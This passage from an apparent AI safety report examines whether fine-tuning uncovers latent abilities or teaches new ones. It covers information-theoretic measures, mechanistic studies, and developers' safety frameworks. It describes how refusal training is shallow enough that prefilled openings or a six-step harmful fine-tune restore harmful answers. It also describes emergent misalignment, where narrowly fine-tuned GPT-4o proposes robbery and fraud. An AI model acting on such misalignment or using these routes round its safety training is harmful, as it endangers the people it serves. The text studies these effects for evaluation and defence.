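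They add that one example can contribute no more bits to EDL than its label contains, which is 2 for a four-option question, even when the example gives far more information about the rule. This is right on average but not for every example, because an answer to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits to encode, though such answers are correspondingly rare.

### Training a hundred random parameters

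EDL estimates how much information went into the weights. Another approach is to limit that amount in advance by training only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports experiments that trained only randomly chosen parameters. It measured success by what share of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning this training closed.

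Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered rose with the number of parameters along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. This pattern held for different kinds of task and for models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models.

Suppose that training 100 parameters recovers 50% of the gap, training 10,000 recovers 95%, and the recovered share is a logistic function of the logarithm of the parameter count. Then training 10 parameters would recover about 19%, and training 1,000 would recover about 81%. Beyond the midpoint, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

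A hundred trained parameters can store far less new information than a LoRA adapter, which has millions. At 32 bits each, they hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about seventy words of plain text. If the parameters were chosen at random, their positions add no information about the task. Fine-tuning therefore can't have added more than this to the model, however large the dataset or long the training. If that is enough to close half the gap on a difficult task, most of the information needed to close it must have come from the pretrained weights.

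The 95% result supports a weaker conclusion. Ten thousand parameters can hold up to 320,000 bits, about as much as 7,000 words of text, which could teach someone a good deal. Trained parameters probably hold much less than this maximum, but the limit alone doesn't show that fine-tuning didn't teach the model the capability.

A pretrained model may lose many points by continuing a question instead of answering it, and a hundred parameters might be enough to correct this. Part of the recovered 50% of the gap would then come from learning the answer format rather than from the ability being measured.

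Earlier researchers had trained many more parameters. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) trained roughly 125,000 randomly chosen parameters, or 0.1% of the total, in the small language model OPT-125m. The model averaged 62.06 over eleven tasks, compared with 62.36 after full fine-tuning.

A low count may also mean that the task is easy. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a small image model needed more random dimensions on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) than on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), although the two versions of the model were almost the same size. One could distinguish an easy task from a stored ability by training a network with no pretraining on the same task, with the same hundred trainable parameters. If it learned nothing, the difference would have to come from pretraining.

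### Bits needed to elicit and bits needed to teach

*Bits That Count*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, used EDL to compare eliciting an ability with teaching one. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information to reach a comparable level. A few bits in a single example often unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. The tasks were arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

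Donoway and colleagues preview what seem to be the same experiments. They used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As expected, per-example EDL in arithmetic and reasoning fell throughout when the ability was latent and rose at first when it was absent. Shuffling the answers brought EDL down to nearly zero.

The most informative control varied what a model knew beforehand. The experimenters first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured EDL on the target task. After this earlier training, fine-tuning on the target task looked like elicitation rather than teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Since the target task stayed the same, the earlier training is the obvious explanation. The comparison resembles the one between filtered and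 unfiltered models, but it takes much less compute because it adds knowledge to a finished model.

This is good evidence that EDL responds to stored ability, but the experimenters had just deliberately taught the model the ability in question. An ability that a model learned incidentally during pretraining may take more bits to bring out, for much the same reason that deliberately locked abilities may be unusually easy to unlock.

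The same preview connects EDL to the size of an adapter. Small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, or more than 1 for teaching. An adapter with 1,000 trainable parameters would fall behind after 10 to 100 bits for elicitation and after more than 1,000 for teaching. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the threshold is lower for elicitation, the easier task, because the data contains little new structure to encode when the model already has the ability. They treat the thresholds as observations that still lack a theoretical basis.

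Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 models and found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in most post-training situations. The company searched for the best learning rate in each condition, which matters because a badly chosen rate can make an adapter look too small. The result suggests that most fine-tuning datasets require a model to learn less than an adapter can store. It doesn't show whether a model already had an ability it shows after fine-tuning, since a large enough adapter can also store new material.

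*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses a different measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance when it has access to a model. The hypothesis is, roughly, that post-training mostly brings out what pretraining supplied. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to do well at mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. Across checkpoints from the course of training, however, strong performance often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes before post-training, while less than a kilobyte was enough afterwards.

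A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, and a gigabyte is 8 billion. A gigabyte program can hold a library's worth of information, so a good result achieved with one is little evidence of what the model's weights already contained. These program lengths are also only upper bounds on the shortest length possible, because there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

### Reweighting what a model can already reach

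Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from what the model could do before training, whereas EDL starts from the training data. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviors in this set more likely, and capability creation if it changes the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so nearly everything would otherwise count as accessible.

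They work the idea out for a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward $R$ for its answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, the best possible result of the training is

$$q^*(y\mid x) \propto p_0(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

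The training reweights the probabilities that were already there. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same request, this gives

$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose $a$ is a million times less likely than $b$ in the base model. The first term on the right is then $\ln(10^{-6}) \approx -13.8$, in units called nats, so the reward term must be 13.8 for the two answers to be equally likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1.38 is enough.

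The change is rapid once the reward term nears that value. At 9.2 nats, the rare answer is a hundredth as common as the other, and at 18.4 nats it is a hundred times as common. A benchmark score could therefore jump during training even though every successful answer was possible from the start. Li and Liu warn against mistaking such a jump for a new ability.

A probability of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, which is also how many bits Alice would need to send such an answer the first time it came up. Li and Liu's equation describes how rare one answer to one request is, while EDL depends on whether sending a few rare answers lets Alice send the rest in few bits.

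However, the equation only describes where training ends up if it works. Training can fail because it can only reward answers that the model produces. Someone who draws 1,000 samples has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million answer at least once, while someone who draws a million has a 63% chance. Reinforcement learning failed for this reason on the locked models that produced random tokens. A large company may therefore be able to access a behavior that an individual can't, because it can draw more samples.

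Li and Liu distinguish four situations, which run from pure elicitation to pure creation:

- The base model already produces the behavior reliably, and training only makes it steadier.
- The behavior is rare but turns up if one samples often enough. Training can then raise scores a great deal by making it common.
- The behavior lies behind a barrier, because it requires a chain of unlikely steps. Ordinary sampling loses the thread before the end, and progress requires something that preserves good partial attempts, such as a search procedure or a reward for each correct step.
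- The base model gives the behavior no probability at all, and only new information or a different learning process can help.

The boundary between the second and third situations seems blurry. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step task right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, since $0.5^{20} \approx 10^{-6}$. This behavior is rare but accessible with a budget of a million samples, and behind a barrier with a budget of a thousand. With the smaller budget, a method that rewards each step would be creating a capability by Li and Liu's definition, even though the model could already do every step. Many people would say instead that the ability was already stored in the model and the method made it more reliable.

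Their account is more useful on the source of the training data. Demonstrations can teach a model abilities it lacked if a stronger model or a search procedure produced them, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify abilities it already had. They therefore reject the common view that training on demonstrations can only imitate while reinforcement learning discovers. To judge how much a harmful fine-tune added, one needs to know who or what wrote the training answers, because the name of the training method is little help.

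The account also suggests a test without training, in which an evaluator samples the original model many times and checks whether good answers ever appear. If they do, fine-tuning may only have made them more common. The test doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options will produce the right answer at least once in four tries 68% of the time. It works better for long answers, which are almost impossible to get right by luck, but only if the model doesn't refuse to answer.

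Li and Liu concede that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no single correct estimate. They also acknowledge that their equations leave out how an algorithm moves through the space of weights, which affects what training achieves in practice.

### A difference of degree

None of these measures has a natural threshold between eliciting a skill and teaching it. In the experiments, the EDL of the two often differed by a factor of 100, but the experimenters had set up the models either to have the relevant skill or to lack it. Real tasks often involve some eliciting and some teaching, so their EDL could fall anywhere in between.

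EDL also depends on the training procedure. If the learning rate in the invented example were too low, the elicited model's loss might fall evenly over twenty examples instead of dropping after one. Its EDL would then be 18 bits instead of 1.9, even though the weights contained the same ability. A better procedure might therefore need less information than the measured EDL. A low EDL with a large improvement is fairly good evidence that the ability was mostly present before fine-tuning, but a high EDL may only reflect inefficient training. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks.

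EDL leaves out any information in the questions, even if they contain long passages of technical text, because Bob is given the questions and needs only the answers. Donoway and colleagues have so far worked out the theory only for training on example answers, not for reinforcement learning.

The tasks in *Bits That Count* were all harmless, and dangerous ones may depend on a skill that few test questions require. EDL is an average over the test questions, so a skill needed in 1% of them hardly affects it. Suppose a model can write out a whole recipe except for the oven temperature, and there are 32 plausible settings. Learning the right one takes 5 bits. The EDL is tiny, so the result looks like elicitation, but the model could not have produced a working recipe without those 5 bits.

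In the oven temperature example, the missing 5 bits are easy to get because anyone can look the temperature up. If they came from years of unpublished laboratory work, an attacker would find them very hard to get, but the EDL would be the same.

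## What changes inside the network

EDL and similar measures are based only on the model's predictions. Anyone with the weights can also compare the network's internals before and after training. If fine-tuning uncovers an ability, the parts that carry it out should already exist, and training should mainly change what activates them. Some of those parts should form during training if fine-tuning teaches the ability instead.

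A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons, which process it. Heads and neurons read from a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. At the top of the stack, the network turns this list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers test whether the stream contains a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the information from the stream. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, so researchers also need to alter the network's activity, or delete part of the network, and check whether the output changes as expected.

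### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small networks and artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each network had. By their definition, a model has an ability if a linear readout from at least one layer gives the right answers, even if the model never outputs them. Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, theirs doesn't require a prompt that works, so it can cover abilities that no prompt elicits.

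In the main experiment, they pretrained a network to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter *a* got the most practice. The letter *b* got between 0.1% and 30% of it, depending on the run. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b*, in many runs on strings where *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. The network could solve these strings by really counting *b*, or it could count *a* as before and add one. If $f$ is the old ability, the shortcut is

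$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call the small addition $g$ a wrapper. To test for one, they deleted the neurons whose removal most improved the networks' ability to count *a*'s. In networks that had rarely been trained on *b* before gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and reduced performance on the new task. Removing so few neurons would be unlikely to restore the old ability if fine-tuning had overwritten it. Probes could also still read the number of *a*'s from the activity of most of the fine-tuned networks.

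They then retrained the networks on the original task and timed the recovery. Networks that had often practised *b* in pretraining counted *a* correctly again after 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely practised it took about 3,000. A control network pretrained on *b* took 4,500 steps to learn *a* and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, so for rarely practised letters the speed of recovery is weaker evidence than the deletions.

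The design also made wrappers more likely, because the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut that the network could take by using its old ability. In a network that Jain and colleagues had built by hand to count *a*, the attention heads still attended to *a* after gentle fine-tuning, and shifted only when the learning rate was higher and the data had no shortcut. Under similar conditions, some networks that had been trained very little on counting *b* did learn to count it, so fine-tuning can build a new ability even in this setting. The finding that it rarely does so applies to learning rates ten or a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

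A second experiment is closer to harmful fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues trained language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then fine-tuned them in six ways to stop writing plot twists. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models to write twists again. The control was a model pretrained on stories without twists. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model.

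| Steps of training on twists | Six models that had learned twists and then been trained not to write them | Model pretrained without twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12–69% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–88% | 31% |
| 300 | 50–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–94% | 81% |

Some of the six had never fully stopped writing twists, so the fairest comparison is between the control and the two that also started at 12%. After 30 steps those two had reached 56% and 44%, against the control's 31%, and after 300 steps 69% and 81%, against 44%. The same training worked faster on the models that once had the skill. But 3,000 steps were enough to teach it to the control, which then looked no different by this measure, so an evaluator who saw only the last row couldn't tell which model had stored the ability.

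The percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from perhaps sixteen stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. It fell quickly in the six models, within 30 to 300 steps, and never fell as low in the controls.

### Abilities that interventions reach before prompts do

A wrapper hides an ability that the network once displayed. A network could also have an ability it has never displayed, because pretraining built the mechanism for it without connecting that mechanism to any request. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found something like this in small image generators.

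Park and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and regularly asked for a small blue circle, a combination missing from the training data. In some of the five runs, the generator could draw one after about 8,000 training steps, while in the others it still couldn't when training ended. From about 6,000 steps, however, the researchers could get small blue circles in every run, either by adding the component for "blue" to the network's internal activity or by exaggerating the colour in the request.

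Such an intervention probably doesn't supply the answer itself, because then it should have worked at any stage of training. Before about 6,000 steps, none of the methods produced the right picture, and they started working at about the same point. Park and colleagues also transplanted the module that interprets requests from a fully trained network into earlier versions of the same network, and this started to work at about the same stage as the interventions. So the later part of training seems mostly to have taught the network to connect requests to an ability it already had.

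The result partly held for photographs of faces. A generator trained without images of women with hats did not learn to produce them on request in two million steps, although changing its internal activity could make it produce them.

This is the clearest example of reading (b), an ability that the weights support but ordinary requests don't bring out. However, it concerns image generators during their original training, not language models during fine-tuning, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that combining a size with a colour is a very simple task. The exaggerated colour was also a request, so in the case of the circles, an inventive enough user could have found the ability without changing the weights.

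### What preference training does to toxic language

Safety training is also a kind of fine-tuning, so the same question applies. If safety training removed the machinery for harmful output, a later harmful fine-tune would have to rebuild it.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that readily continues some prompts with insults. They reduced this behavior by using DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. DPO, which Łucki and colleagues also used, trains a model on preferred and rejected answers.

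Their analysis concerns the blocks of neurons. When a block reads the residual stream $x$, it adds

$$\sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a vector $k_i$ that determines what activates it, and a vector $v_i$ that it adds to the stream when active. The function $\sigma$ keeps the contribution close to zero unless $x$ matches $k_i$. To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

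DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors almost exactly as they were. That alone proves little, because DPO barely changed any other weight either. The main evidence is that when Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score returned to 0.458 and the text stayed as fluent as before. If DPO had erased what these neurons contribute, activating them more strongly could not have restored the toxicity. They conclude that DPO made many tiny changes across the layers, which together shifted the activity away from whatever triggered the toxic neurons.

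Later work has corrected part of this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each pre-DPO model, they set chosen neurons to their average post-DPO activation and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced.

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that moved away from toxicity |
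|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |

(The last column is calculated from the published toxicity scores. A figure above 100% means that the neurons together reduced toxicity by more than DPO did.)

The most toxic neurons explain some of the effect in GPT-2 but almost none in Llama or Gemma. About half of all the neurons moved away from toxicity and the other half towards it, and the overall improvement was the net effect. Stimulating seven neurons would therefore probably not undo DPO in a newer model. But the vectors $v_i$ were again almost unchanged after training. Yang and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about where DPO acts, but they agree that the model keeps its toxic vocabulary.

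Toxic language is also an easy case, because every model trained on internet text has learned the words. A model may have only part of the knowledge needed for a dangerous procedure, and these experiments can't show whether safety training leaves that knowledge intact.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the versions that Meta and Google had trained to refuse. Both versions of a model read the same 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out, and at each position $k$ in the answer the experimenters measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

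$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose the base model starts with a refusal 10% of the time and the safety-trained model 99% of the time. If we count only two outcomes, refusal and no refusal, the divergence at the first token is about 3.2 bits. If a word later in the answer has a probability of 50% under one model and 52% under the other, the divergence there is about 0.001 bits.

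For both pairs of models, the divergence between the base model and the safety-trained model was far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. If safety training had removed the ability to continue a harmful answer, the safety-trained models would have predicted the later tokens much worse than the base models, and the divergence would have stayed high.

When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text that such an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training needed to do little more than make these openings likely. The safety-trained models' share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than 50% as the experimenters supplied more of a harmful answer's opening.

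They then tracked a harmful fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples. At the start, the model's loss was much higher on the first few tokens of the training answers than on the rest, so those tokens drove most of the change. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The large role of the first few tokens explains why such a small dataset affects refusals so much. In EDL terms, much of what the model had to learn from the data was how to begin its answers.

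The low loss on later tokens is also evidence against reading (c) for these requests, because the model could already predict most of each answer once the answer had begun. It is weaker evidence about difficult tasks, since the harmful answers in the comparison came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and may have been fluent without being technically good.

Researchers have offered two explanations for the pattern. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training data. People don't naturally write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, and a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to the training procedure. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that control them receive corrections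 from many parts of the answer, while the corrections for later tokens are weaker.

Changing the data helps considerably, so the procedure is not the whole explanation. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used DPO with the examples arranged in stages and measured how strongly the trained models suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. Safety training can thus affect tokens well into an answer, but suppressing harmful tokens for longer still doesn't remove the knowledge behind them.

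Some of what a model learns about harm applies beyond the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that probes separated harmful answers from harmless ones more and more clearly as the answers went on, provided they read the model's activity at a special token inserted into the text. So the models' internal activity carried information that the answer in progress was harmful, even though the models often continued it.

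*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense, but cites the 2024 findings as evidence. The paper's own model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and the effect of training was spread across the whole assessment. Models that reason at length before answering may therefore not fit the pattern found in 2024.

### Emergent misalignment

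Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers whose code contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it expressed a wish to harm or control people,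 or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Training on each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the sets of correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Other models respond similarly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmful data from three fields and found misaligned answers in 16.67% to 35.00% of cases, while training on good data from the same fields rarely produced any.

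The loss of safety training can't be the main explanation, because the effect was about as strong in a helpful-only GPT-4o. That model scored 7% before the fine-tuning because of a few narrow faults, but it was not generally misaligned.

Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training may have drawn on something already present in the model. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

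### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that represents a layer's activity using a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activity, and many correspond to a recognisable theme. They built on evidence that broad behaviours such as refusal and toxicity depend on only a few dimensions of a model's activity.

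1. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activity as it ran, to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted the most effective ones from the fine-tuned models' activity.
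4. They looked up which texts activated the ten features with the strongest effect.

The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were related to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Neither change should have made much difference if the feature's activity had been only a side effect of the training.

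Wang and colleagues explain why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject also changes its answers on others. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a malicious persona because this makes the bad advice more likely, which lowers the training loss. The same persona also influences the model's answers about money and power, so those change too.

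The misalignment that insecure code caused in GPT-4o was easy to reverse by fine-tuning the model on a small number of good examples (120 in one part of the paper and 200 in another). After retraining on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After retraining on good health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, the figure was 0.5%, but this version still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The general misalignment and the specific habit of writing insecure code therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

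The method is biased towards finding that fine-tuning reused existing features. Because the autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, it can describe a fine-tuned model only using those features, and would probably miss one that fine-tuning had created. The steering test reduces this worry, since it caused misalignment in a model that had never had the harmful training. This shows that an existing feature is sufficient for the behaviour, but fine-tuning could still have added something else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy, with brief training and a conspicuous effect, and that studying longer training might require different tools.

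*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found a similar pattern in its four models. Only 7% to 27% of the features changed in activity, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change. In every model, the features that grew stronger included some for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

### A disposition is not a skill

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a model can hold a latent *disposition*, a way of behaving that it doesn't normally show but that modest training, or none, can bring out. This is evidence about propensity and only weak evidence about dangerous ability, since a model needs no special skill to suggest robbing a bank. The test questions were requests for opinions and everyday advice, and the grader judged the intention behind an answer, not whether a plan would work.

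The training data didn't teach a dangerous skill. GPT-4o had written both the good and the bad examples, so it could already produce everything they contained. At most, the fine-tuned models became better at giving wrong answers. Adding the toxic persona to GPT-4o made it recommend illegal acts more often, but this doesn't show that it knew how to carry them out.

Fine-tuning a model on hazardous material may change its general attitude as well as its knowledge, and an evaluator may mistake the change in attitude for expertise. The evaluator may also underestimate the model's capabilities, because a model that has taken on a persona prone to bad advice may give wrong answers to technical questions it could have answered correctly.

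### New connections between old parts

Most of these experiments concern tasks the model could already do before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that this biases the results. Earlier researchers compared circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, before and after fine-tuning, and found that training only added a few components to the existing ones. But one standard task was identifying a person in a sentence, which GPT-2 already does with about 98% accuracy, so there was little left to learn.

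The researchers fine-tuned three models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models at first got mostly wrong, such as addition, least common multiples and continuing a sequence. A circuit consists of nodes, which are components such as attention heads and blocks of neurons, and edges, which carry information between them. To find the important edges, the researchers used problems that were not in the training data. They compared the network's activity on a problem such as 12 + 7 with that on a slightly altered one such as 12 − 7, estimated how much each edge contributed to the difference in the answer, and kept the top 5%.

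They repeated this at several points during fine-tuning. Between consecutive points, they counted the nodes that had changed, divided this by the number of nodes in the original circuit, and averaged the results. They did the same for edges. In the three tasks with numbers in the main results, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The new connections were mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers stayed nearly the same.

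The fine-tuned model used largely the same nodes as before, but the edges between them changed. This suggests that fine-tuning neither built the ability from nothing, which would probably have added many new nodes, nor only switched on a finished circuit, which should have left the edges unchanged. A related experiment on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 supports the same conclusion, because combining the circuits for subtraction and multiplication gave a fair approximation of the circuit for the whole problem.

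These numbers have limitations, however. A small model has a few hundred heads and blocks but many thousands of possible connections, so high overlap is easier to achieve between nodes than between edges. The average also includes the changes at every checkpoint, so an edge that repeatedly crosses the 5% cut-off for the circuit counts several times. And a head that stays in the circuit may function differently after fine-tuning, because its weights have changed.

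The existence of a circuit before fine-tuning also doesn't show that the model already had the ability. The method scores a circuit by how faithfully it reproduces the full model's performance, which was poor on these tasks, so a circuit can score well by reproducing wrong answers. Probing the original models for the right answers, as Jain and colleagues did with their counting networks, would test more directly whether the ability was stored.

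Still, this is the best reason to doubt that every quick improvement comes from removing a wrapper. On tasks a model is genuinely bad at, fine-tuning may add some new organisation. That fits the mixed cases in which a model has the component skills but has never combined them. The training set was also much larger than in the refusal experiments, with around 4,000 problems for most tasks, so there was more opportunity to teach the model something new.

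### Hazardous skills remain almost unexamined

None of these studies traced how a network carries out a hazardous task in biology or cybersecurity. They examined letter counts, plot twists, coloured circles, insults, refusals, bad advice and arithmetic. The work on emergent misalignment trained models on insecure code, but it measured their conduct rather than their skill at attacking computers.

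The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Le and colleagues, and Łucki and colleagues, recovered hidden or unlearned biology knowledge by altering a model's internal activity. Both groups used multiple-choice questions and did not test whether a model could plan or carry out a procedure.

Practical obstacles explain part of the gap. Circuit analysis works best with short answers and with pairs of problems that differ in one small way. A laboratory procedure or an attack on a computer network takes many steps, can succeed in several ways, and is hard to grade automatically. Publishing a detailed map of how a model performs such a task could also be dangerous.

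Probing for dangerous knowledge would be simpler, but a failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. Probes found almost none in Li and colleagues' unlearned model, yet Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge from a model unlearned in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models would allow a better-controlled comparison. If fine-tuning on the same biology documents strengthened existing features in the unfiltered model but had to create them in the filtered one, that would be direct internal evidence of the difference between uncovering a dangerous ability and teaching it.

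## What developers' safety frameworks ask of fine-tuning

Many AI companies use a safety framework to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. This public document sets out which levels of ability the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model reaches one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such documents in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve developers have published one.

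The framework affects how hard a company tries to bring out latent abilities. A helpful-only model lets testers avoid refusals, but fine-tuning on the dangerous task is the most direct way to find an ability that no known prompt elicits, or one that an attacker could cheaply teach.

### What the documents ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary OpenAI anticipates could extract from the model. Testers use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. They also use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, which may require a separate variant. OpenAI adapts these measures to the access it expects outsiders to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The framework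 doesn't expressly call for fine-tuning a model that stays on the company's servers.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest it has published. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

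OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The table compares the three documents.

| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* |
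|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in tests of dangerous ability | Expected if OpenAI will release the weights | Not mentioned in the chapter on risk assessment | Not named, though "other augmentations" could include it |
| Whose efforts the tests should match | The adversary in the threat model, at the high end of what OpenAI expects | Not specified | Whoever is likely to build a system with the model in the threat scenario |
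| Version of the model | One that almost never refuses | Not specified | Various checkpoints or versions, with no mention of a helpful-only model |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | Treats results as a lower bound | Treats results as a lower bound and adds unspecified "safety margins" | Sets alert thresholds that leave a buffer |
| Result of crossing a threshold | Safeguards before release and, at the highest level, during development | No release unless further measures reduce the risk enough | Protection for the weights, and a safety case before outside release |

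(A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use.)

Google DeepMind says it tries to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering). A tester could follow this policy with or without fine-tuning.

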